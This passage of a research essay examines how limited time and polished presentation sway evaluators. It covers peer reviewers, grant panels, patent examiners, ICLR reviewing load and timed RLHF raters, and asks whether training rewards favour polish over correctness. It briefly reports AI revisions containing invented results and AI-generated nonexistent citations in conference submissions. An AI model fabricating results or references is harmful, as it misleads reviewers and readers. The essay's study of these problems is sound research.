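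Neither trial varied how polished the papers looked, so the missed errors could be simple oversights. They would still matter for training, because missed errors alone can make the reward favour polish, as in the earlier example. The *BMJ* result also suggests that giving evaluators more time would help only so much. Two hours is forty times as long as the raters in the opening case had, although a trial report takes much longer to check than most model answers.

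### How far grant panels agree

Grant panels also discuss applications, so one member could catch what another missed. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), three reviewers read each application and score it from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discusses the better-scoring half, every member gives a final score, and NIH multiplies the average by ten. NIH doesn't let researchers watch real meetings, so Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) set up four mock panels with 42 experienced reviewers for *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*. The panels drew on the same pool of 25 real cancer research applications and spent about 15 minutes on each application they discussed, to match the time pressure that reviewers describe in real meetings.

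Pier and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement within panels averaged 0.09 before discussion and 0.67 after, while agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05. Members of each panel had moved towards each other, but the panels had settled on different scores. One application received final scores of 20, 29 and 50 from three panels, and the fourth panel ranked it too low to discuss.

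In one recorded panel, all three reviewers of an application had announced a final score of 4 when the chair remarked that 4 was a very high score for work with such serious problems. All three changed to the worse score of 5, and the application finished with 50 points. They had changed their minds about what a 4 means, without learning anything new about the research. In another panel, the reviewers had started from the same average, 3.0, but the application finished with 30.

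According to Pier and colleagues, Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) also found that discussion did not make scores more reliable. Their study randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels, which judged the same 65 real applications to the Academy of Finland. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, a literature review, puts the agreement between individual reviewers in that study at around 0.23. Some studies cited in *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* estimate that discussion moves only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line.

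In a second paper from the NIH project, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues estimated the agreement between reviewers at zero. They concluded that an application's fate depended more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed. A member of the team said in Hamilton's article *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018) that each reviewer was consistent, but that reviewers differed in how they turned the number of weaknesses they found into a score.

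Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, object that all 25 applications were good. NIH had funded every one of them, either at once or after revision. Reliability in this sense is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals:

reliability of one score = variance between proposals / (variance between proposals + variance between reviewers of the same proposal)

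If all the proposals are about equally good, the numerator is close to zero and so is the reliability, however skilled the reviewers are. Erosheva and colleagues used 2,076 NIH applications covering the whole range of quality and found a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. When they kept only the top two thirds, their estimate dropped to zero. Part of that drop comes from their method, because they selected the top proposals using the same scores whose agreement they then measured. Even so, NIH reviewers can tell strong proposals from weak ones but have great trouble ranking the strong ones, which makes the 2018 result much less alarming.

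RLHF raters often face the harder of these two tasks, because both answers come from the same model and may be about equally good. A shared preference for polish then decides more of the comparisons. Suppose polish adds 0.4 to an answer's score in the Bradley–Terry model. If the two answers are equally correct, polish raises the polished one's share of the judgements from 50% to 60%. If the polished answer is much worse, and would score 2 points lower without the polish, its share rises only from 12% to 17%.

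*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a European fellowship programme, reports very good agreement between reviewers, even before they met. But, as with raters, high agreement can come from a shared bias. None of these panel studies changed how a proposal was presented or compared longer with shorter reading times. Most of the disagreement in the mock panels existed before the meetings began, so the 15-minute discussions can't explain it.

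In *Peer review: Risk and risk tolerance*, Gallo and Schmaling (2022) wrote mock comments from a lead reviewer, varied the risks and weaknesses the comments mentioned, and asked other reviewers to score the proposals. The risks predicted the scores more strongly than the strengths did. Most members of an NIH panel also depend on other reviewers' comments, because only three members are assigned to read a given application closely and the rest rely heavily on their reports. Applicants who know this have a reason to write proposals that give readers nothing to worry about, either by choosing safer research or by describing risky research less openly.

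### Whether clear writing is part of merit

Feld and colleagues argue that writing is an important part of a paper's quality because it helps other scientists and policymakers understand the ideas. On this view, editing makes a paper better, so the economists weren't mistaken to give edited papers higher scores, and reviewers who ignored the editing would be misjudging the work.

There is a good argument for rewarding clear writing in a scientific paper, since people will have to read it. For a model's answer, it depends on the developers' aim. If they want a helpful explanation, clarity deserves credit. If they want the right answer to a question about a long document, a wrong answer deserves no credit for being clearly written, and the clarity may make it more harmful.

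Padding a review by repeating the paper's abstract doesn't improve it and takes up the reader's time. The 0.56-point gain for padded reviews is therefore hard to explain as a reward for merit. It might reflect a belief that longer reviews show more effort, which evaluators could hold however long they had to read.

Experiments can also change the substance and keep the wording. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) had 108 computer science researchers review a fake paper whose main result appeared in an animated graph. The animation played properly for one group, showing an improvement of 0.40 on a five-point scale, but was stuck for the other group on an early frame showing an improvement of only 0.02. A reviewer who saw the stronger result had a 64% chance of scoring the paper's evaluation higher than one who saw the weaker result. The chance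 of giving a higher overall score was 59%, though that difference could just about be due to chance.

A result twenty times as large moved the overall score no more than useless padding did in the NeurIPS experiment, where the corresponding figure was 64%. I wouldn't use these figures to rank the two effects, because one study used a fake paper and the other used real reviews, and they used different scales.

 

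The researchers had frozen the graph on purpose to test whether reviewers would stick to their first scores. They told the second group that a technical error had occurred, showed them the working animation and let them revise. The revised scores were similar to those of the group that had seen the full result from the start. These reviewers responded to the evidence when shown it, which is encouraging for methods that point evaluators to what matters.

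Neither design shows why better writing helps a paper. A fuller experiment would make a sound and a flawed version of each paper, write each version both plainly and well, and give reviewers either a short or a long time. Three explanations would then predict different results:

| Why better writing raises scores | Effect on a sound paper | Effect on a flawed paper | With more time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
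| Clear writing is itself merit | Score rises | Score rises equally | Effect stays the same |
| Clear writing makes checking easier | Score rises | Score falls, as more reviewers find the flaw | Effect shrinks |
| Polish stands in for checking | Score rises | Score rises | Effect shrinks |

An experiment with a single time limit can show whether clear writing makes checking easier, because only then would good writing lower a flawed paper's score. It can't show whether the economists value good prose for its own sake or rely on it in place of checking, because both would raise the flawed paper's score. Varying the time would separate these two explanations. If the economists valued good prose for its own sake, they should value it as much after an hour as after five minutes, but if they relied on it in place of checking, its effect should shrink as they get more time.

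### Varying time and presentation together

None of these experiments varied both the time limit and the presentation. They show that experts give credit for surface cues and miss serious errors under fairly ordinary conditions, but not that haste is the cause. Comparing the studies doesn't establish that either, because the economists with their 4.5 minutes and the *BMJ* reviewers with their two hours were doing different tasks.

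An experiment that varied reviewers' time limits would need a large sample. Feld and colleagues estimated the bonus for editing at 0.20 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.095, from 300 judgements. If the true bonus were 0.3 for hurried reviewers and 0.1 for unhurried ones, 300 judgements split between the two time limits would usually be too few to detect the difference, because its standard error would be about 0.19, nearly as large as the difference itself. An 80% chance of detecting it would take roughly 2,100 judgements, or 210 economists judging ten papers each. Feld and colleagues had to invite 167 economists to recruit 30.

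AI developers could do this more easily, since they already pay for tens of thousands of comparisons. Spending three minutes each on half of 2,100 judgements and thirty minutes each on the other half would take about 580 hours of rating. Developers could also use questions with known answers to test directly whether extra time reduces the credit that raters give to polished wrong answers. They would have to enforce the time limits, because evaluators don't necessarily use the time they have. The economists took little more than half of the eight minutes suggested. Outside experiments, time per item sometimes varies for administrative reasons, as for patent examiners, but then nobody controls how polished the work is.

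## What happens when evaluators have less time or more work

Every time the US Patent Office promotes an examiner, it gives her fewer hours for each application. An examiner has 45.1 hours for an application in artificial intelligence at pay grade GS-7, but only 23.4 at GS-14. For compound tools, one of the least complex fields, the allowance falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2. Researchers can therefore study how the same person judges similar work when she has less time.

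### Patent examiners who lose hours

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, found that when examiners' time to review applications was reduced, they checked applications less and granted more of them. In the 2014 working-paper version, they analysed 1.4 million applications filed in or after March 2001 and decided by July 2012.

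Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner with herself at other grades, because the people who stay long enough to reach the senior grades may have been more lenient all along. Each promotion cuts an examiner's allotted hours by about 10 to 15%. They also adjusted for her years of experience, which was possible because promotions don't come at fixed intervals, so examiners with equal experience can have different time allowances. Supervisors distribute applications more or less at random within a group of eight to fifteen examiners, so an examiner doesn't start to receive better ones after her promotion.

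With fewer hours, patent examiners searched less for prior art, meaning earlier patents and publications that might show an invention isn't new. They also made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner has to argue that a skilled person would have found it obvious to combine several earlier documents. Going from pay grade GS-7 to GS-14, which roughly halves the hours, raised the grant rate by 9 to 19 percentage points, or 13 to 28%. If every examiner had as many hours as those at GS-7, the Patent Office's overall grant rate would fall by about 14 points.

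The rate goes up because patent law presumes that an application meets the requirements, and an examiner has to grant the patent unless she can give a reason to reject it. If she runs out of time before she finds the flaw, she has to approve the application. These errors all favor the applicant, even though the examiner has no preference for weak inventions. Raters who lean towards polish also make errors in one consistent direction.

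Lighter supervision could also raise grant rates, since the last two promotions let an examiner sign off on first some and then all of her own decisions. But the earlier promotions cut her time per application without changing who signs off, and Frakes and Wasserman found no change in bonuses or in how examiners earn credit for their work. Experience doesn't explain the pattern either, because in some of their analyses grant rates fell with each year of experience and jumped at each promotion.

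Showing that the extra grants are mistakes is harder. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time make the right decision on average. If junior examiners are too strict, granting more would be an improvement. Owners were less likely to renew patents that examiners granted after promotion, and later patents cited them less, so the extra ones were probably weaker than average. But this would happen even if every extra grant were correct, because applications that only just meet the standard for a patent are weaker than the average granted application, however strict that standard is.

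### A second opinion from Europe

In *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, Frakes and Wasserman (2020) judged whether the grants were sound by checking whether the European Patent Office also allowed patents on the same drug inventions. Drug companies almost always apply in both the United States and Europe, the legal requirements are similar, and patent scholars regard the European office as the more careful examiner. The study focused on secondary patents, which cover features such as a drug's dosage or how patients take it. After examiners were promoted, they granted more secondary patents, and the share of those that the European office also allowed fell by about 10 percentage points.

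The European office also makes mistakes, but it has no reason to make more of them on an invention just because an American examiner was recently promoted. Its mistakes should therefore add noise to the result rather than create it.

Promotion made no difference for patents on active ingredients. A chemical structure defines the invention precisely and makes prior art easier to search, so examiners presumably still had enough time after their time was cut. This fits the prediction that time matters only relative to how long the work takes to check. The effect on secondary patents was also stronger when the American examiner couldn't have seen the European office's search report.

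In February 2010 the Patent Office gave all examiners two more hours per application, regardless of promotions. For the drug patents in the study, examiners at GS-11 had nearly 25 hours on average and those at GS-14 had less than 18, so the change gave them roughly a tenth more time, nearly as much as an examiner loses with one promotion. The validity of secondary patents, as measured by European decisions and by lawsuits, improved. Something else that changed in 2010 could have caused this improvement, but it would not explain the effect of promotions, which come at different times for different examiners.

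Frakes and Wasserman also estimated what would happen if examiners had 50% more time to review secondary drug patents. One year of such reviews would bring forward the arrival of cheaper generic drugs by a combined 16.9 years across the affected drugs, and the savings on lawsuits alone would exceed the cost of the extra examination. Whether the public would gain overall depends on how many new drugs companies would no longer develop. Evidently, checking can be worth much more than it costs and still not get done, because the office that pays for the extra hours doesn't bear the cost of bad patents.

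These studies provide the best evidence that experts miss more flaws when they have less time per item, but they didn't measure how well the applications were written. This evidence supports only part of the first link in the chain. The rest depends on what evaluators do when they find no flaw. Patent examiners must by law let the application pass. A rater who compares two answers still has to pick one, and surface cues are the easiest thing to go by. If developers instead ask her to judge one answer at a time and flag any errors, an answer without a flag passes, as it would under the patent rule.

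### Deadlines and hours

Experiments with shorter deadlines seem to contradict all this. In *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014) gave some of 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* six weeks to write a report and others four. Referees with the shorter deadline submitted their reports much sooner, with little or no effect on quality.

But the journal did not limit how long referees spent reading, so they may have started sooner. The gap between the deadline and the time per item is even wider in patent offices. An applicant may wait several years for a decision, but the examiner spends an average of nineteen hours on the application, including correspondence with the applicant.

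A deadline can still reduce the time per item for people who put off the work. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (Bogner and Verdecchia, 2026) cites an analysis of machine learning conferences which estimated that AI had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of review text. AI-assisted reviews tended to be shallower, and were more common close to the deadline and among reviewers with low confidence. This is only a correlation. A reviewer who submits at the last minute may be short of time, but may also care less about the paper.

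### More papers to review

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, publishes its reviews, so reviewing load is convenient to study there. Submissions rose from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025 (*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2026). The 2026 conference had 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers (ICLR, *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process*, 2026). By early November 2026, the next conference had 40,458 submissions with public ratings and 125,048 reviews (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, 2026).

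These totals do not measure how long reviewers spent on each paper. The 2026 figures come to 4.2 reviews per reviewer and 3.9 per submission. *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*, a report on Slashdot, puts the average assignment at five papers in two weeks, which a senior programme chair called much higher than in the past. Arbuzov and colleagues use a working figure of three hours per review, so five papers would take fifteen hours on top of a reviewer's regular job. Some reviewers will find the time and others will read faster, but the conference has no record of which they did.

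Reviewing is also shared unevenly, which averages hide. In *Peer Review at Capacity*, journal editor Moreno (2026) cites a biomedical study in which 20% of researchers did between 69% and 94% of the reviewing. If the busiest reviewers are also the best, as editors who keep asking them presumably believe, any extra work falls first on the people whose judgement is most valuable.

Overload can't raise ICLR's acceptance rate the way it raises the rate of patent grants, because the conference accepts a roughly constant share of submissions. That share stayed between 26% and 33% from 2017 to 2025 and was 27.4% in 2026. Hurried reviewing would instead change which papers get in, which the acceptance rate doesn't show.

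Evidence from the reviews is mixed. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) finds that reviews have become shorter since their length peaked in 2022, and that reviewers have become less confident. However, greater load is only one possible cause, because ICLR also changed who had to review during this period and in 2025 tested an AI system that suggested improvements to reviews. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) compared reviews from several conferences on six quality measures and found no consistent decline in the median. But the median reflects the typical review, and would barely change if the worst fifth got much worse.

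Reviewers of the same paper are also repeating each other more. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) found that the overlap between their criticisms at ICLR rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027, while the number of new problems a third review added to those in the other two fell from 6.12 to 5.46. One possible reason is that reviewers are handing the job to AI models. Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, found that AI had written 21% of the 2026 reviews entirely, according to the Slashdot report.

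That is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In 2026 and 2027, pairs of reviews that Gusev's detector flagged as AI-written overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than pairs of unflagged reviews. Even if reviewers had switched from never using AI to using it for every review, that difference would account for only about half of the 9.3-point rise. AI assistance that the detector missed could explain more of the rise, and hurried reviewers who all stop at the most obvious problems would also overlap more. Whatever the cause, a conference that collects three reviews now gets fewer than three independent checks.

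### What overloaded reviewers report

Bogner and Verdecchia surveyed 120 people who review software engineering research, and 110 of them named high workload and competing priorities as a main obstacle to better reviews. Respondents wrote an estimated 25 to 32 reviews a year on average. When asked about the most common faults in other people's reviews of the same papers, 82 said the reviews were shallow or very short.

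These answers are self-reports from volunteers, and they are biased in the respondents' favor. Of the 120 respondents, 103 rated the reviews they wrote as high or very high in quality, but only 29 said that about the reviews they received. It is also easier to blame workload than a lack of skill or interest. Still, 64 respondents said they were assigned papers too far from their expertise, a problem that more time would only partly solve.

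The survey also asked reviewers why they reject papers. The most common reason was a lack of methodological rigour, with 101 mentions, while only four people mentioned poor presentation. That count may understate the influence of presentation, because the questionnaire did not list it as a reason and those four had to write it in. Reviewers may also not know that presentation affects them. In the editing experiment by Feld and colleagues, economists rated the edited versions of papers higher without knowing that they had been edited.

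Chakravorti, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, interviewed 14 people who oversee reviewing at AI and human–computer interaction conferences. All of them said reviewers were overloaded long before AI writing tools appeared. One said that committee members had 8 to 15 reviews to write for a single conference. Moreno writes that reviews written under pressure may concentrate on presentation and miss weaknesses in method. This is his opinion as an editor, and he gives no data on how often it happens.

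### Ratings that move closer together

Review scores might provide better evidence about judgement under load. Arbuzov and colleagues fitted a statistical model to five years of ICLR ratings, using scores from before authors replied to the reviews. In the model, the correlation between two reviewers' underlying opinions of the same paper fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027. They first looked for signs of careless reviewing but found none. From 2023 to 2025, when the rating scale stayed the same, the variance among ratings of the same paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05. The variance between papers fell much more, from 0.73 to 0.49. Fewer papers stood out, and by 2025 six in ten ratings were either just above or just below the acceptance threshold.

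Arbuzov and colleagues conclude that overload did not make reviewers careless, but having less time doesn't necessarily make scores more scattered. In the two-cue example, an evaluator who has checked little doesn't trust her own findings much, so she keeps her score close to the average for work that looks similar. If evaluators' time falls from twelve minutes to one, the variance between items drops from 0.67 to 0.28, while the variance among evaluators of the same item drops only from 0.14 to 0.12. A cut to three minutes would raise the variance among evaluators slightly, to 0.18. Hurried but sensible reviewers could therefore produce much the same pattern as the one seen at ICLR.

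Easier polishing could also produce this pattern. If AI tools made every item equally polished and evaluators with three minutes kept scoring as before, the variance between items would fall from 0.39 to 0.18, and the disagreement among evaluators wouldn't change. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest two further explanations: the new submissions may mostly be middling papers, or reviewers may have become reluctant to give top marks. The ratings alone don't support any of the four explanations over the others.

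Arbuzov and colleagues simulated each year's conference and calculated what share of the accepted papers would be in the top 32% if a very large number of reviewers had rated them. This share fell from 63.9% in 2026 to 58.5% in 2027. Only 0.7 of those 5.4 percentage points came from noisier ratings. The rest came from changes in how the conference was run, which used a rating scale with four levels instead of six and about three reviews per paper instead of nearly four. With so few ratings on so few levels, 21% of the simulated papers tied at the cutoff. A conference can therefore give each paper less attention in total even if every reviewer reads as carefully as before.

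In the simulation, a paper's quality is whatever its reviewers agree on, so if all reviewers overrate polished papers, polish becomes part of the quality score. The simulation therefore measures how much guessing affects the result, but not the effect of any bias the reviewers share.

Reviewers can also come to agree more without selecting better papers. In 2025, the correlation between two ratings of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after authors replied and reviewers talked. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated reviewers who moved their scores in similar ways without learning anything new. The correlation still rose to 0.26, and the selection got worse, with the share of deserving papers falling from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real replies may have corrected some mistakes, but the increase in agreement is not evidence that they did.

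### Journals that reject by default

Unlike the Patent Office, most journals reject by default. An editor who sees no strong reason to send a manuscript to reviewers can reject it at once, which also saves the reviewers' time. A hurried editor may therefore reject more good papers whose merit takes a while to see, rather than accept more bad ones.

In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied the 6,957 manuscripts submitted to the management journal *Organization Science* since January 2021. Submissions were 42% higher in the period starting in January 2024 than in the equally long period from January 2022 to November 2023. This figure may understate the change, because about half of the earlier period came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Gartenberg and colleagues used Pangram's software to score abstracts for AI writing, and they attribute nearly all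 of the growth to manuscripts with some AI text.

If AI sold editors on weak papers by making them look good, manuscripts with the most AI text should have done well. They did badly:

| AI score of the abstract | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 69.6% | 3.2% |

One reason is that the AI text was not especially polished. It used less passive voice and hedging than human text, but it had longer words and more jargon, and it scored about 1.3 standard deviations lower on a standard measure of readability. Based on Gartenberg and colleagues' estimates, a difference of that size is associated with a rejection rate only three or four percentage points higher at this first stage. The full gap was 26 points, so editors were mostly reacting to something other than hard-to-read prose.

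After adjustment for readability and AI use, the journal's rate of rejection without review was about 32 percentage points higher for teams from institutions outside the English-speaking countries. Using AI did not narrow this gap, although these teams ought to have gained most from AI help with writing. The gap may come from differences in topic or method as well as from language.

When Gartenberg and colleagues compared manuscripts by the same author, those with more AI text no longer did significantly worse, while readability still mattered. This is plausibly because authors who rely heavily on AI tend to submit weaker research, and editors notice. That would be good news for evaluators with a growing workload. But the study can't rule out that AI polish works when authors use it well, because manuscripts edited until the AI's text reads naturally would get low AI scores and count as human-written.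 Manuscripts with a score of 15–30% did at least as well as those with lower scores, although the difference could be due to chance.

The journal's records also contain evidence that authors respond to rewards. After a ranking of business schools by publications in selected journals appeared in 2005, some schools published far more in those journals. Gartenberg and colleagues matched 48 of these schools with 48 that had published as much before 2005 but responded less to the ranking. After ChatGPT arrived, submissions with substantial AI text rose more at the schools that had responded more. This fits the assumption of Liu and colleagues that authors shift towards work aimed at acceptance when such work becomes easier to produce, although the two groups of schools may differ in other ways that affect their use of AI.

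### Thin attention and cheap polish

Reviewers' workload grew at the same time as papers became easier to polish, and either change could make acceptance a worse guide to merit. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes a study of ICLR called *Flooded Gateways* (Knight, 2026). Submissions grew by 25% a year before ChatGPT and by 59% a year afterwards. Among 18,787 submissions, the link between acceptance and later citations weakened. Knight proposes that a larger volume spreads reviewers' attention more thinly, and that easy polishing makes good presentation less useful for sorting papers.

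The weaker link could have other causes. Acceptance may itself bring citations by making a paper more visible. A conference that accepts several times as many papers gives each one less visibility, so the link could weaken even if reviewers chose as well as before.

Evidence that AI increases output is also weaker than it looks. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. They estimated that authors who started using AI increased their output by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, three large preprint sites. Wang and colleagues report that Renault and colleagues (2026) objected to the method because it dates an author's use of AI from the first paper that a detector flags, and authors who are already writing more papers are more likely to have one flagged.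 In simulations by Renault and colleagues, the method produced similar increases even when AI had no effect.

Kusumegi and colleagues also examined the papers' language and concluded that complex writing, once a sign of good research, had become an unreliable one. This finding matters more here than the increase in output. It fits the two-cue example's prediction that when polish becomes easy to produce, evaluators will keep using it to judge quality even though authors have broken the correlation between the two.

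Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, found that grant applications with more promotional language had up to twice the chance of funding. The projects were also more innovative by the study's measures, and the resulting papers received more citations, so panels that responded to the language may have chosen well. Since this is a correlation, the language may not have influenced the panels at all. But AI models can now add such words to any application, so funders have less reason to treat them as a sign of quality.

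The effort needed to improve a paper's presentation also seems to have fallen faster than the effort needed to improve its substance. Wang and colleagues describe a system that rewrites papers while keeping their scientific content fixed, and experts often preferred its versions. When reviewers' requests called for new code or experiments, AI revisions of 12 ICLR papers fell well short of what the human authors had done, and some contained invented results. Newer models have probably narrowed that gap, but it makes sense that presentation improved first, because a system can rewrite a paragraph without running code or experiments.

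Some authors have let AI produce their reference lists, which used to be fair evidence that the authors had looked at the literature, or at least that the works existed. At ICLR 2026, many submissions cited documents that did not exist. The organisers searched for these citations with software, had at least three people check each flagged paper, and rejected papers with confirmed cases. False references are easy to confirm, but checking them took time from an already busy committee. NeurIPS, another conference, reported in *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* that 28.2% of 969 submissions to that track got the highest possible AI score from the detector Pangram.

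To separate the two causes, researchers need to measure more than scores and acceptances:

| Measurement | If reviewers only have less time | If polish only becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent per review | Fall | Stay the same |
| Planted errors that reviewers report | Fall | Stay the same |
| How well polish predicts merit among submissions | Stays the same | Falls |
| Credit that reviewers give for the same polish | Rises | Stays the same at first, then falls as they learn |

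The last row is the most useful for AI training, but none of the records described here include it. Readability scores and reviewers' marks for presentation would allow a rough version, but papers with sound methods often have clear prose too. Researchers would need to hold the substance fixed, as Feld and colleagues did by editing existing papers. Repeating that experiment every year would show whether reviewers were giving more credit for the same edit.

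Older data can help separate the effects of reviewers' workload from those of AI writing tools, because reviewers were busy before these tools made polished writing easy to produce. The patent records end in 2012, so AI writing tools can't explain why examiners with fewer hours missed more. ICLR was also growing quickly before ChatGPT. If acceptance was already becoming a worse guide to merit in those years, easier polishing can't have been the only cause.

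Another approach is to compare kinds of work that take different amounts of time to check, as *Execution and Evaluation* did with ICLR reviews. A reviewer can often judge a table of benchmark results faster than a long proof, so a shortage of time should harm reviews of proof-based papers more. Reviewers were already less confident about proof-based papers than about others, and the gap widened after 2023. But reviews of proof-based papers did not become shorter or more divided relative to reviews of other papers, and there was no detectable difference between the two groups in how the relation between scores and later citations changed. On this evidence, reviewers became less sure of their judgments of proofs, but those judgments did not get measurably less accurate, although citations may be too crude a measure to reveal an error in a proof.

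## How people who rate AI answers work and what they favour

AI developers rarely publish how long their raters get for each answer, whereas patent examiners' time allowances are on record. Most public information comes from workers who have spoken to journalists or unions, and from a few research teams that timed their own annotators.

### Time limits that workers report

Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported for Bloomberg on the contractors who checked answers from Bard, then Google's chatbot. According to internal documents, they had as little as three minutes to audit an answer. They had no special expertise in the topics, which ranged from medication doses to state laws.

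The guidelines also told raters to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, and said that judging helpfulness did not require "a rigorous fact check". When a sample answer about Michael Jackson got the date of the film *Moonwalker* wrong by five years, the guidelines called this a minor error. That is reasonable for a film, but a rater who has learned to let small errors pass has less reason to look things up. Some of this leniency would have remained even without a timer.

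*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15 of them. Among those surveyed, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One contractor on Google projects checked facts all day, with five minutes per task. A worker at another vendor had five minutes to check YouTube videos that could last three hours. Some five-minute tasks on Outlier, a platform for AI training work, involved reading an essay, grading it and writing feedback.

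Some workers said they earned nothing for time beyond the estimate. At the survey's median wage of $15 an hour, a five-minute task pays $1.25, so a rater who takes ten minutes earns $7.50 an hour. Limiting paid time discourages checking even if the software never cuts anybody off. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because the estimate was too short, and 33% did so every week. Skipping tasks avoids some hurried judgements, but it may leave the answers that take longest to check with the raters most willing to judge them quickly.

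Lack of expertise can have the same effect as lack of time. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised answers that they couldn't judge, but in late 2024 it began to encourage them to rate the parts they understood. A non-chemist rating a chemistry answer is likely to understand only its tone and structure, and a few more minutes wouldn't help her judge the chemistry much better.

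Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google’s AI Is Being Trained by an Army* summarises a September 2025 *Guardian* investigation that found similar pressure at GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google. One rater said she had to work faster on medical topics such as chemotherapy for bladder cancer.

### What the testimony can establish

Workers can see the timer, so their accounts are good evidence that such limits exist, and Alba's documents support those accounts. But the accounts don't show how common the limits are. The union and TechEquity circulated their survey on social media and through worker networks, where people with complaints were probably more likely to answer. The accounts also overlap, since Rachael Sawyer, a GlobalLogic rater, spoke to the *Guardian* and is also quoted in Fraizer's *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (2025). Fraizer covers a labour dispute during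 which GlobalLogic dismissed three workers involved in a union campaign. The dispute gives workers a reason to stress bad conditions and the company a reason to play them down.

Workers also can't tell whether haste made their ratings worse, and contractors told Alba that they didn't know where their feedback went. Google told her that ratings didn't directly affect its models' output, and that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone and presentation instead. In 2025 it also told the *Guardian* that the ratings help to measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models".

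If so, these ratings aren't a training reward, and the second link of the chain fails for this group of raters. But the word "directly" still allows an indirect effect. If engineers compare two versions of a model and release the higher-rated one, the ratings still favour whatever hurried raters like. Choosing between a few versions exerts much less pressure than thousands of training steps, so any distortion should be smaller. Google's reply also doesn't cover other developers, and the union's report lists RLHF among data workers' jobs.

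### Times that researchers logged

Research teams have a better record of how long a comparison takes, at least for their own annotators. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, logged 419 seconds, or seven minutes, for choosing between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question about a document. They had left out extreme times to reduce the influence of breaks. (Their main interest was a method in which annotators also mark good and bad passages, which took only 9% longer.)

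A five-minute limit would cut those seven minutes by more than a quarter, and a three-minute limit by more than half, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ. Even with seven minutes, annotators didn't agree closely. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47. If each side wins half of the comparisons, two annotators picked the same answer about 74% of the time.

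Times can also vary a lot between people doing the same task. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories and answered six questions about each pair. Their median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. Each pair was about 1,000 words long, which takes four minutes to read at 250 words a minute. To read a whole pair in 108 seconds, the fastest student would have had to read more than 550 words a minute, even without answering the questions.

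The researchers kept that student's ratings. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* explains that the student had extensive training in fast reading and kept a steady pace, and that removing the ratings revealed no unusual skew. These are fair reasons, but a steady pace is weak evidence of careful reading, since someone who skims every story would also keep one.

The story researchers used their timings to check for carelessness, and CH-Wang and colleagues used theirs to compare costs. Neither team reported whether fast judgements favoured different answers from slow ones. There seem to be no published data on whether the time raters spend is related to a preference for longer or more confident answers.

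Even accurate records of how long raters take might be misleading. Raters probably spend longer on pairs of similar quality, where a small preference for polish decides more of the comparisons. Slow judgements could then appear more influenced by polish than fast ones, even if extra time makes every rater more careful. Researchers would have to assign time limits at random to avoid this problem.

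### What ratings favour besides correctness

Length is a common cue. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical cases were systematically longer. Answers with higher Bradley–Terry scores also tended to do worse on the criteria that mattered most for safety. This is more worrying than a taste for length alone, because the preferred answer would on average be less safe. The pattern held for both short and long case descriptions, so it isn't confined to cases that take a long time to read.

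These are correlations, and length itself may not be what attracts people. A longer answer contains more information, which readers may value, and more claims that can be wrong. In some fields, good work also needs more length. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which covers legal tasks, points out that quality in law often depends on edge cases and attention to detail, which take more words.

*compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people compare answers from different models. Its team warns that users may favour answers that are longer, more confident, chattier or full of emojis, and that some may vote without reading both answers carefully. Users may also give too much weight to an answer's opening, or see a model as more reliable because it responds quickly. These are warnings about possible bias in the data, not measurements of it.

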